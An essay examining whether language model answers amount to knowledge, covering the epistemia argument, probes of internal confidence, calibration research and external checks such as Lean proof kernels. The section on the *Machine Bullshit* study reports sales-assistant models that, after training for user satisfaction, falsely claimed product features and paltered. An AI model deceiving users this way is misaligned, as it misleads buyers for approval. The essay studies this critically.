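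Neither this argument nor the one about epistemia depends on error rates. Hicks and colleagues make a claim about how a text is produced, which would hold even if nobody read it. Epistemia also involves how the text affects people who would otherwise have to judge for themselves. If an editor checks every sentence of a chatbot's draft, the draft is still bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, but the editor is still evaluating it independently.

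A weakness of the older argument is that a model could be indifferent to the truth and still give answers that vary with the facts. A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature in the same way, without the thermometer caring about it. Someone deciding whether to believe a model needs to know whether its answers vary with the facts. Hicks and colleagues accept that a bullshitter can be more accurate than chance, so users can't judge how far to rely on a model just from its indifference.

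### The argument in steps

Combining the two arguments gives a stronger case than either makes alone:

1. Developers train language models to produce likely text rather than true text.
2. Models trained this way have no means of forming, testing or revising beliefs.
3. Their answers are fluent, confident and finished, and people take these features as signs of accuracy.
4. People therefore tend to accept the answers without evaluating them.
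5. A belief that neither the system nor the user has evaluated is not knowledge, even if it is true.
6. So where people rely on language models, plausible text takes the place of knowledge.

The claim about training is right about the first stage, but predicting text well requires a lot of information about the world. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. Later training can also reward correct answers directly, as it did in Yang and colleagues' work. Describing a model as a walk on a graph doesn't rule any of this out, because the description doesn't specify how the model computes the probabilities. One could describe a human speaker the same way, by the probability of each next word given everything said so far, without learning whether the speaker knew the subject.

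It is harder to settle whether models lack any means of forming or testing beliefs. Research on internal signals of correctness suggests that a model's internal states often differ between true and false answers. There is also evidence on whether models' claims follow those states.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, placed small models in a virtual shop as sales assistants. Users could see only the prices and asked about a particular feature. The assistant's information about the cheapest product showed that it had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or left the matter open. The researchers compared a model called Llama-3-8b before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction:

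| Information given to the assistant | Claimed the feature before this training | Claimed the feature after it |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

They also asked the models directly, in multiple-choice form, and treated the probability of the answer as the model's belief. Their Bullshit Index compares this probability, *p*, with the model's explicit claim, *y*, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

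$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here *r* is the correlation between a model's claims and its beliefs. An index near 0 means the claims closely follow the beliefs, and an index near 1 means they are almost unrelated. An honest speaker and a consistent liar both score near 0, which fits Frankfurt's distinction. Training for user satisfaction raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models became less committed to reporting the truth but not much more confused about it.

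So indifference to truth comes in degrees, and in this experiment training for approval increased it considerably. That counts against the claim that architecture alone determines how indifferent a model is to truth, but it supports the worry about systems that developers tune to please users. The models were older and had only about 7 or 8 billion weights, so the size of the effect may differ in current assistants.

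The same experiments give some support to the claim that error rates miss part of the problem. Paltering means misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. A fact-checker who looked at one sentence at a time could mark all of these statements correct. After the training, paltering harmed people's buying decisions more than the other three kinds of misleading language in the study, and its estimated harm rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale.

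Models also respond to evidence, though not very well. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models were confident and accurate when given true evidence but responded inconsistently when the evidence conflicted. Irrelevant evidence lowered their confidence, though it should make no difference under Bayesian reasoning, the standard account of how to update probabilities. A defender of the view can reply that a change in probability isn't a revised belief. But if no change in a model's confidence or answers could count as revising a belief, then the premise is true by definition and experiments can't support it.

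Models must produce some text, but that text can be a refusal, so it is also misleading to claim that they must always answer. The low hallucination rates of two Gemini 4 models on AA-Omniscience suggest that these two models often decline, but the rates alone don't show how well they choose when to decline.

The claim that fluency and confidence make answers more credible has better support. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a mock trial in which jurors found more confident witnesses more credible and more expert. In another study they cite, people believed a highly confident eyewitness more than a cautious one, and began to discount misplaced confidence only with experience. Oliveira and colleagues found that people similarly rely on surface cues when judging AI answers. But people who find an answer credible may still check it when a mistake would have serious consequences.

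### The reliabilist reply

Many philosophers would deny that a true belief must be evaluated to count as knowledge. According to Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A child who sees a dog knows that there is a dog without knowing how eyes work. By the same standard, an assistant that is right often enough about a certain kind of question may deserve trust on such questions, even if neither the assistant nor the user can justify the answers.

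Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that language models increasingly meet this standard, but distinguishes reliable transmission from reflective justification, which requires being able to give and assess the reasons for a belief. An engineer can use the Pythagorean theorem without having worked through a proof, but only because someone once found a proof and others could check it. In Hila's view, language models similarly pass on information whose basis people have already established.

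Hila does not expect everyone to work through every proof. When people don't understand the basis of a claim, they should assess the reliability of its source, and they have a duty to apply these standards in their own areas of competence. Reliable answers risk removing the incentive to understand. If enough people stop working through the reasons, society will have fewer people who can correct existing knowledge or add to it. More accurate models could make this worse. The strong claim about error rates needed this further argument, which rests on a prediction about how people will behave.

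Hila's description of models as transmitters no longer fits mathematics, where models have found new theorems and supplied machine-checked proofs. In most everyday uses, though, their answers rest on work that people have already done.

The reliabilist reply has its own difficulty, because asking an assistant can involve different processes that vary in reliability. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was far more accurate on older company earnings than on recent ones. Someone who relied on its average accuracy would trust its answers about recent earnings far too much. Users therefore need some idea of what kind of question they are asking and how accurately the system answers that kind. Judging this takes much less work than evaluating the answer itself, but it is still a form of evaluation.

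Reliabilism undermines the idea that accuracy has no bearing on whether a model deserves trust. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that a language model can neither deserve trust nor fail to deserve it, because it has no beliefs. That may be right if trust involves motives or commitments. But relying on an alarm clock can be wise or foolish, depending largely on how often it works.

### Search, code and other means of checking

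The argument applies best when a model answers from its weights alone. Many assistants can now also search the web, run code and read files. An assistant that writes a program, gets an error message and corrects the program has tested its first attempt against something outside its own text. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that human judgement is part of a loop in which the world can "push back", and the error message seems a fair example of this.

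Proponents of this view still think search, tools and external memory partly mitigate the problem. They could argue that the same text-predicting model chooses the query, reads the result and writes the reply, so it can go wrong at each step. This is true, but people also choose poor search terms and misread documents. The possibility of error is a reason to measure how often the checks work, but it doesn't show that no checking takes place.

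Proponents of this view also object that tools do not give a system understanding or accountability. Accountability matters a great deal when a hospital or court has to decide who is responsible for a mistake. But a calculation can be a good check even though a calculator can't be held accountable.

Hicks and colleagues argued in 2024 that models use a database only to make their responses more convincing. But if changing a date in the database changes the date in the answer, the answer carries information from the database, whatever the model's purpose.

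Tools weaken the claim that the system can't test anything, at least when it uses them and responds to the results, but they don't settle whether people still exercise judgement. The view is therefore easier to defend as a claim about users. Quattrociocchi and colleagues warn that tools can make answers more persuasive, and users still receive a finished answer. Users might therefore check less even if the system checks more.

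### What the view predicts about users

Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that finished answers put users in a position of "epistemic passivity". If so, several things should show up in studies of users:

- Fluent and confident wording should make people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. In signal-detection terms, their criterion *c* should fall while their sensitivity *d′* stays about the same.
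- People should seldom check answers even when checking is easy, and citations should increase acceptance more than they increase checking.
- People who get a single finished answer should do less evaluating than people who get search results for the same question. This comparison matters because plausible text can only take the place of evaluation that people would otherwise have done, and some have always believed the first search result.
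- Practice alone should do little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The eyewitness study suggests that they may do better when they find out who was wrong, and some of the same authors have studied users' judgements with questions about films.

It is sensible to check an assistant's answers rarely if it is right 99 times out of 100 and its mistakes do little harm, so a low rate of checking would not be enough to confirm the view. The view gains support if people check just as rarely where the assistant is often wrong or the stakes are high.

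The view would lose support if people's acceptance of answers closely followed how accurate the answers were, or if people checked more when the stakes were higher. Its holders could still say that epistemia persists because it is built into the models' architecture. But that is a claim about how language models work, and it wouldn't show that plausible text is replacing knowledge among their users.

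## The view that models know more about their accuracy than they convey

Many researchers have found that a language model's internal activity often looks different when an answer is right than when it is wrong. If models had no sense of their own uncertainty, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold, it should look much the same. From this activity and the probabilities behind an answer, researchers can predict whether the answer is right better than a person who sees only the text. On this second view, users go wrong largely because the model contains useful information about its own accuracy that its wording leaves out.

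Miao and Ungar (2026) state this view most strongly in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, where they call overconfident wording "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Here, "know" means only that something inside the model varies with whether the answer is right, which need not imply awareness. The model may have this signal and still word its answer overconfidently, just as a car's fuel sensor may work while the dashboard needle is stuck.

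### The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues

The best evidence about users comes from experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025. They used answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 to 350 multiple-choice questions each from MMLU, a test that runs from high-school to professional subjects. They also used GPT-4o mini's short answers to 336 trivia questions.

The researchers chose questions that spanned each model's range of internal confidence fairly evenly, so low-confidence answers were more common than in ordinary use. The models were right on 55%, 50% and 63% of these questions. On a wider sample of 5,000 trivia questions, GPT-4o mini was right 85% of the time.

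For the multiple-choice questions, internal confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen letter, rescaled so that the four options added up to 100%. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". The 301 participants each rated 40 answers, seeing only the question and the model's explanation.

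In the first experiment, 122 people saw the explanations that the models wrote by default. In the second, 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", in three lengths. Steyvers and colleagues then worked out how people would have done if the wording had always matched the model's internal confidence:

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
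| ECE: model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE: people, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE: people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC: model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC: people, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC: people, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a discrimination gap of 0.14 to 0.19. The calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM2, mostly because people were overconfident. It was only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini, partly because that model's internal confidence was too low.

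People were also more confident in answers with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in answers with short ones (24 to 34 words), and they were least confident when the model gave only a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But the extra text didn't help them judge the answers, since AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

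Matched wording closed about half or more of the discrimination gap for two models, and about a third for PaLM2. These figures are probably a little too high. The researchers reused ratings from the second experiment, keeping those in which the wording happened to fit, rather than running a new experiment with matched wording. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on those same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's AUROC was 0.649 and their ECE was 0.203, both still better than with default explanations.

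Judging the model's accuracy better did not help participants answer more accurately. In the multiple-choice experiments, they adopted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. An honest expression of uncertainty is more useful to someone who can look the answer up.

### How researchers read the internal signals

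The simplest signal of a model's accuracy is the probability it assigns to its answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models' probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that GPT-4 was better calibrated than GPT-3.5. Medical exam answers that GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

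The lettered options matter because a model answering in free text has to divide its probability among "Washington", "George Washington" and every other way of giving the same answer. A low probability may therefore reflect a choice of words rather than doubt about the fact. Even on multiple-choice questions, replacing the last option with "none of the above" made the models that Kadavath and colleagues tested less accurate and worse calibrated.

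Their second method, P(True), avoids the problem of wording. The model first answers freely, then sees its answer again with the options "True" and "False", and the researchers read off the probability of "True". Without examples in the prompt, this probability tended to sit near 50% and was poorly calibrated. It became much more useful when the prompt included worked examples, or several of the model's other attempts at the question. (Agreement between attempts is also a signal in its own right.)

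Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, from the question alone, the chance that they would answer correctly. On trivia, this estimate had an AUROC of 0.864. The estimate rose when the researchers added a relevant source to the prompt, so it reflected the available material as well as the question.

Much of the 2026 work uses probes instead. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They run the model on many answers already marked right or wrong, record the activations, and fit the probe to tell the two groups apart, without changing the model.

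In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied probes to 11 models with between 124 million and 14 billion weights. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested each probe on questions left out of its training. The probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97. Each activation is a list of at least 768 numbers, but two to eight dimensions held the useful information. Within those dimensions, checking whether an answer lay closer to the average right answer or the average wrong one was enough to classify it.

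The signal also affects what a model writes. Qwen2-7B's error rate was 61% when Cho and colleagues pushed its activations towards "wrong" along the probe's direction, and 52% when they pushed them towards "right". Random pushes made almost no difference.

P(True) may be enough for everyday questions. For Qwen2-7B, it had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three sets of questions more ordinary than TruthfulQA's, while probes on the model's activations had 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA itself, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.48, no better than chance, and the probes had 0.93.

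### Why stated confidence is a poorer guide

Users can't see a model's probabilities or activations, but they can ask how sure it is, though the reply is often uninformative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion weights give close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, compared with a model's stated confidence, probes on the same model nearly halved the calibration error and raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15 on factual recall and logical reasoning.

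Stated confidence does carry some information about accuracy, however. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied where it comes from, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They found that the model forms an estimate as it finishes its answer, before it reaches the request for a rating. When they replaced the activations just after a confident answer with those from a doubtful one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The estimate also contained information that the token probabilities did not. Gemma's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, fairly close to the figures for internal confidence in the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested. So how much information is lost between internal and stated confidence depends a good deal on the model and the prompt.

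Miao and Ungar looked inside three models with 7 or 8 billion weights for the gap between what the models know about their accuracy and what they convey. They fitted one probe to how often the model was right and another to the confidence it stated, and found that the two probes' directions were almost at right angles. Random directions in such a large space are also almost at right angles, so the models barely link the two signals, but this doesn't show that they actively keep them apart. When a model rated itself and solved the problem in the same reply, the two directions pointed in opposing ways.

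They then used the accuracy probe to set the stated confidence, pushing the model's activations up or down for each question. On mathematics problems, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen. This shows that the models' activations contained information about accuracy and that their stated confidence could reflect it, but not that the models could have done this unaided, because the researchers transferred the estimate themselves. Not every internal measure is better calibrated than stated confidence. In the same test, the raw answer probabilities had an ECE of 0.68 or more, far worse than that of the models' stated confidence.

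Expressing uncertainty in words loses some information, however well a model chooses them. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean a probability anywhere from 17% to 89%. But many assistants don't give even a vague hedge. In a test of news identification that the paper also describes, ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

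### What later training does to confidence

Training on human ratings barely changed GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams, which was 73.7% before the training and 74.0% after it (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). However, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that instruction tuning and training on human feedback damage calibration even when accuracy improves. One cause, measured by Fein and colleagues, is that reward models give higher scores to unhedged statements. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that a language model trained on such rewards becomes overconfident as a result.

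An early result suggests that the harm training on human feedback does to calibration can be shallow. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way looked badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. Raising the temperature spreads a model's probability more evenly over its options without changing their order. The training had exaggerated the models' preferences without scrambling them, as one would expect if the problem lies in how models express their confidence.

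Overconfidence has causes other than human ratings. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that most of the harm to calibration came from instruction tuning, an earlier stage in which a model learns from example replies, and that feedback training added little. Rewards that don't depend on human preferences can also cause overconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several reward schemes and found that rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident models. Under that scheme, a wrong answer gets the same reward whether the model calls it certain or doubtful.

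*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a penalty based on the Brier score. With *y* as the outcome, as in that score, and *q* as the model's stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right. If it states 90%, its average reward is 0.40 − 0.49 = −0.09. If it states 40%, its average reward is 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16, and no other figure gives a higher average. This training made stated confidence much better calibrated, even on kinds of questions not used in training, without reducing accuracy. That supports the communication view, since a model could hardly learn to state useful confidence without some internal information to base it on.

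Rewards may not be the full explanation. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has written an answer, the most likely text to follow is an explanation that supports it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a related finding that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from the user.

### Whether the signals carry over to new questions

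A probe is of little use if it works only on the subject it was trained on. The confidence estimate that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia worked well on arithmetic (AUROC 0.928) but poorly on math word problems (0.624) and programming (0.687). The probes that Cho and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA transferred less well. They averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets and scored below chance on a fourth, although a new probe trained on that fourth set reached 0.99. Each set had a clear signal, but the signal's direction differed from set to set.

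Training on several sets at once is a partial remedy. It raised the averages on new sets to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models tested. Even a developer who trained on far more subjects wouldn't know how well the probe worked on a subject nobody had thought to include, and users most need a warning on obscure subjects.

These signals may also not amount to self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict one model's mistakes from another model's activations. Overall, this worked about as well as using the model's own activations. The models they compared got the same questions right or wrong about 80% of the time on facts and 75% in mathematics, so a probe can do well just by detecting that a question is hard. Where the models differed, using a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on facts and none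 in mathematics.

When a model is said to "know" that it is wrong, this often means only that the question is of a sort that models get wrong. That makes the word "know" less apt, but it only slightly weakens the practical case for telling users. A user who is about to rely on an answer would benefit from either warning, and default explanations convey little of it.

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions or very short answers, and Cho and colleagues gave their models answers that were already written. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this limitation. Its models read news articles, reasoned at length and then forecast events in their own words. Probes on the models' activations were much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. The written reasoning was also incomplete. In 23% of cases, it did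 not reflect the change when the researchers removed an article that strongly affected the forecast.

Even these forecasts were only a few words long. A page of advice about a tenancy dispute might contain 20 claims, one of them false, and the tenant couldn't work out from a single score for the page which claim to check. The models in most of these studies are also far smaller than today's leading ones, whose activations outside researchers usually can't see.

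### When a model is internally sure and wrong

The most serious objection is that internal signals may track how strongly a model holds an answer rather than whether the answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of error. In the first, a model asked where an obscure person was born may name a city with no real link to that person. In the second, it may say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because its training text closely connects him with that city. Internally, the second kind of error looks much like correct recall of a fact. On Llama-3-8B, detection methods spotted the first kind with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the second with only 0.48 to 0.69.

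Errors from strong associations made up 16% of that model's mistakes overall, but about 29% on the best-known subjects, which people often ask about. Training the model to decline didn't solve the problem either. It learned to refuse 82% of the questions that led to errors of the first kind, but only 33% of those that led to the second.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Lu collected cases where a model's judgement of its own answer was clearly mistaken, such as a model that gives 197 for 14 × 14 and assigns an 86% probability to that being correct. Probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones tended to rank wrong answers that the model judged correct above right answers that it judged wrong. This held when the probes were transferred between mathematics and films, and on TruthfulQA.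 Lu selected these cases deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common they are.

Against this objection, Cho and colleagues' probes did detect misconceptions that P(True) missed completely, which is evidence that activations can hold more information than the model's own verdict. But the probes were trained on other misconceptions from the same set, and they transferred badly. They may have learned to recognise typical popular myths rather than falsehood in general. I think Lu's result makes this explanation more likely, at least until someone shows that a probe trained on one kind of confident error can detect another.

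*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the term "faithful calibration" for a match between a model's wording and its internal confidence, as distinct from a match between its confidence and the facts. Better communication can achieve only the first kind of match. It would help with the many errors for which a model's internal confidence is low, but a perfectly faithful model that had learned to associate Obama with Chicago would still state with full confidence that he was born there.

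## The view that trust must rest on checks outside the answer

If a model wrongly associates Barack Obama's birth with Chicago, a user can't detect the error from the model's wording or its internal confidence. On a third view, trust should therefore rest on evidence outside the model, such as a document, a calculation, or a record of how often similar answers have been right.

### Why the wording cannot settle it

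The argument is that any feature that might mark a grounded answer, such as a precise date, an admission of doubt or a quoted source, is only text, which a language model can write without having the facts. If a user asks when Anthropic restored access to its models, an assistant that is guessing can name a date with as little hedging as one that has the official notice. A reader who doesn't already know the date can't tell which answer to believe, however carefully they read.

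This shows that we can't tell for certain from an answer's wording whether it is grounded, but wording could still be good evidence. Inventing a detailed report takes a person some work, so detail is usually a reason to believe a person's report. But a language model can produce an invented report with as little computation as a grounded one. Training on human ratings can also make a useful cue less reliable, for example by leading the model to add expressions of doubt that are unrelated to how likely it is to be right.

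Some answers can be checked without outside evidence. If an assistant answers that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying, without knowing how the model found the numbers. Readers can also spot an error when a text gives two incompatible dates for the same event. The argument therefore applies mainly to claims that can't be verified or refuted from the text alone, which include most claims about the world.

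### From two possible worlds to an impossibility result

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) turn this argument into theorems. Their example is a question about what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In world A the study exists, and an honest model reports its conclusion. In world B there is no such study, and an honest model declines to answer. The model receives only the question, which is the same in both worlds.

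They call a model honest, with a margin of error *ε*, if it gives the right response with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*. Since its probabilities depend only on the question *q*, they are the same in both worlds. To be honest in both, it would need

$$\pi(\text{correct answer} \mid q) + \pi(\text{decline} \mid q) \ge 2(1-\varepsilon)$$

If *ε* is 0.1, the sum would be at least 1.8, but probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The same contradiction arises for any *ε* below 0.5.

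A search could solve this problem, because it would return different documents in the two worlds. The second theorem concerns whether a model could learn to use those documents honestly. A supervisor, human or automated, rewards the model's answers but can check an answer only if doing so takes no more than a fixed amount of effort. If checking a plausible invention takes more effort than that in both worlds, the supervisor sees the same text and gives the same reward. The rewards then can't teach the model to answer in one world and decline in the other.

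Adding supervisors doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous one passed on. But the result doesn't cover a supervisor who goes back to the original answer and looks something up.

The theorem's assumptions are strong. A printed encyclopedia would also fail the first test, since the same page can't be right both in a world where Yamamoto published the study and in one where he didn't. Readers only need it to be right in the actual world, where its editors gathered their facts. A model's weights also depend on the actual world, through the training text. The theorem matters most for facts that the text covers poorly, such as recent, private or obscure ones.

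The second theorem assumes that the supervisor never has the resources for the check that matters and that lessons from less demanding checks don't carry over. But they sometimes do. When Yang and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers, the models also became more accurate on facts that had not appeared in that training. Mason and Anand also limit their claims to supervision after a model is in use and leave out training in which annotators can spend as long as they like on each example, so the claims don't cover much of how developers could teach a model to be honest.

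### What a limited amount of checking buys

Mason and Anand propose that systems export additional data along with the text. This could include the probability of each token, summaries of the model's internal activity and pointers to the documents it retrieved. Their experiment mainly uses entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability when choosing a token:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_v^{(t)} \log p_v^{(t)}$$

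Here $p_v^{(t)}$ is the probability of token *v* at position *t*. Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one token and rises as more tokens become plausible. Mason and Anand argue that entropy is harder to fake than wording because it is a by-product of the computation that chooses the words. Exporting it adds about 2.4% to the cost of running the model.

They put 200 questions to four models with 4 to 8 billion weights. Half the questions had answers, and the other half asked about things like invented people, invented papers and future events. Without any checks, 75.8% of the 800 responses were acceptable. The researchers then ranked the responses by a warning sign, checked the most suspicious 10%, 20% or 30%, and replaced any fabrications they found with a refusal:

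| How responses were chosen for checking | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (calculated) | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| By length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

The random row is calculated from the 24.2% of responses that were wrong rather than measured in the experiment, and it assumes that checking a wrong response always corrects it. At the 30% budget, entropy removed about 60% of the errors, length about 49%, and random choice would have removed 30%. Counting words requires only the text, yet it achieved much of entropy's gain over random choice. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which show only that some grounded and invented answers look alike.

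The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, so they tended to be more confident in invented answers than in true ones. Reversing the ranking would make it useful, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72, but a supervisor could know to reverse it only after comparing the ratings with the ground truth. In the work by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma's stated confidence needed no reversal.

Entropy has a similar problem. Mason and Anand describe fabrications as having low entropy in some places and high entropy in others, and they report that the signal reverses for citations, where invented references have lower entropy than real ones. They acknowledge that entropy measures confidence rather than truth, so it would miss the error about Obama's birthplace. Of the methods in the table, only the citation lookup uses an outside source to flag suspicious responses. It added little to the overall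 score, partly because only 25 of the 200 questions involved invented citations.

These percentages are unlikely to hold in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of questions are unanswerable. One of the tested models also helped grade the responses, although one of the paper's two authors reviewed 80 of the grades and agreed with 75. Many users couldn't apply the method because developers of leading models often don't release token probabilities.

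### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics has the strongest outside checks. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes. (Other counts differ, perhaps because OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised to add more code over time.)

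A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one mechanically, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. In Lean, a small program called the kernel verifies the steps. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this as a trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. The kernel will accept any valid proof, even one that a model reached by guessing, and reject any invalid one, regardless of who wrote it or how convincingly it reads.

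People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The formal statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement but would reject any attempted proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof.

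A checked proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. About 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI didn't claim that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

Some formal statements are much harder to check than others. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) cites a major OpenAI result on the Riemann zeta function. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard library. By contrast, the company Axiom Math's formal version of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had met no one who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are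 right is that the proof succeeds, since a badly wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

The written explanation of a theorem can also be wrong even when the theorem itself has been proved and checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. Readers can rely on the Lean proof for the result, but they have to check the written proof too if they want to understand or reuse the method.

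The checker can also have bugs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very effective at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, and that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of these, con-leche, has a formal proof of consistency, but Lean's official kernel checked that proof, and the proof assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Con-leche's developer, Breitner (2026), writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being asked to. Using several kernels makes it unlikely that one bug will let a false proof through, but people still have to accept something without a further check.

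Mason and Anand's own theorems show how much a successful check can leave unverified. Lean verified their proofs, but the proofs assume that a supervisor can't tell the two worlds apart. Whether real supervisors are in that position is an empirical question that Lean can't settle.

### Questions without a checker

No program can verify that a contract is fair or that a patient's back pain needs a scan. Many everyday questions have only a partial check, such as a public register or an official notice, and these can be wrong. Some forecasts can't be checked until it is too late to act on them. If people trusted only answers that came with something like a Lean proof, they therefore couldn't trust the answers to most of their questions.

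Checking also takes time, although in mathematics that time has fallen sharply. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. Even so, the proof ran to 13 million lines, and Xena's author had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores to check it. Looking up a deed or repeating a blood test has not become faster in the same way.

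When a check costs something, it is worth making only if the expected loss from an error is larger. If *p* is the probability that an answer is right, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one and *C* the cost of a check that would catch the error, the condition is

$$(1-p)\,L > C$$

If an answer is 95% likely to be right and an error would lose $400, a check is worth up to $20. If the answer is 99.5% likely to be right, a check is worth up to $2. To apply this rule, a user needs to estimate that likelihood before checking, using past results or signals such as the model's internal confidence. So even under this view, signals in the model are useful for deciding which answers to check.

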